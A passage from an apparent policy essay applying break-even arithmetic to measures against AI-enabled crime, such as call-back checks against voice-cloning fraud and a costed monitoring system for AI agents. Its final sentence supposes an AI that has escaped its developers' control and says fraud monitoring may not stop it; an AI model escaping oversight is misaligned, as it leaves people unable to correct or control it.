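The method works much better for AI-enabled crimes that happen often. Suppose criminals use AI to imitate executives' voices and trick a bank's staff into sending money. The bank could require staff to call the executive back before every large transfer. If the checks cost $20 million a year, each fraud costs $500,000 and the checks stop 40 percent of them, the threshold is:

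**$20 million ÷ ($500,000 × 0.40) = 100 frauds a year**

The bank can check whether it suffers that many. It can also introduce the checks at half of its branches and compare the losses, which replaces the guess of 40 percent with a measurement. Cyberattacks on hospitals or small businesses may be common enough to study in the same way. Attackers can still adapt or move to another bank, but investigators can look for signs of that in later cases.

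Some measures might reduce both ordinary harm and the risk of an AI catastrophe. If a system for monitoring AI agents costs $50 million a year and prevents $60 million a year in ordinary fraud, it repays its cost regardless of how likely extinction is. Shulman and Thornley make the same kind of case for their pandemic measures.

If the system prevented only $30 million of fraud, an analyst would subtract that from the cost and ask whether reducing the risk of extinction is worth the remaining $20 million. The system would break even if it reduced that risk by about 6 in a billion, a threshold almost anyone could claim to meet. The fraud figures would not help check that claim, because a system that catches criminals may do nothing to stop an AI that has escaped its developers' control.
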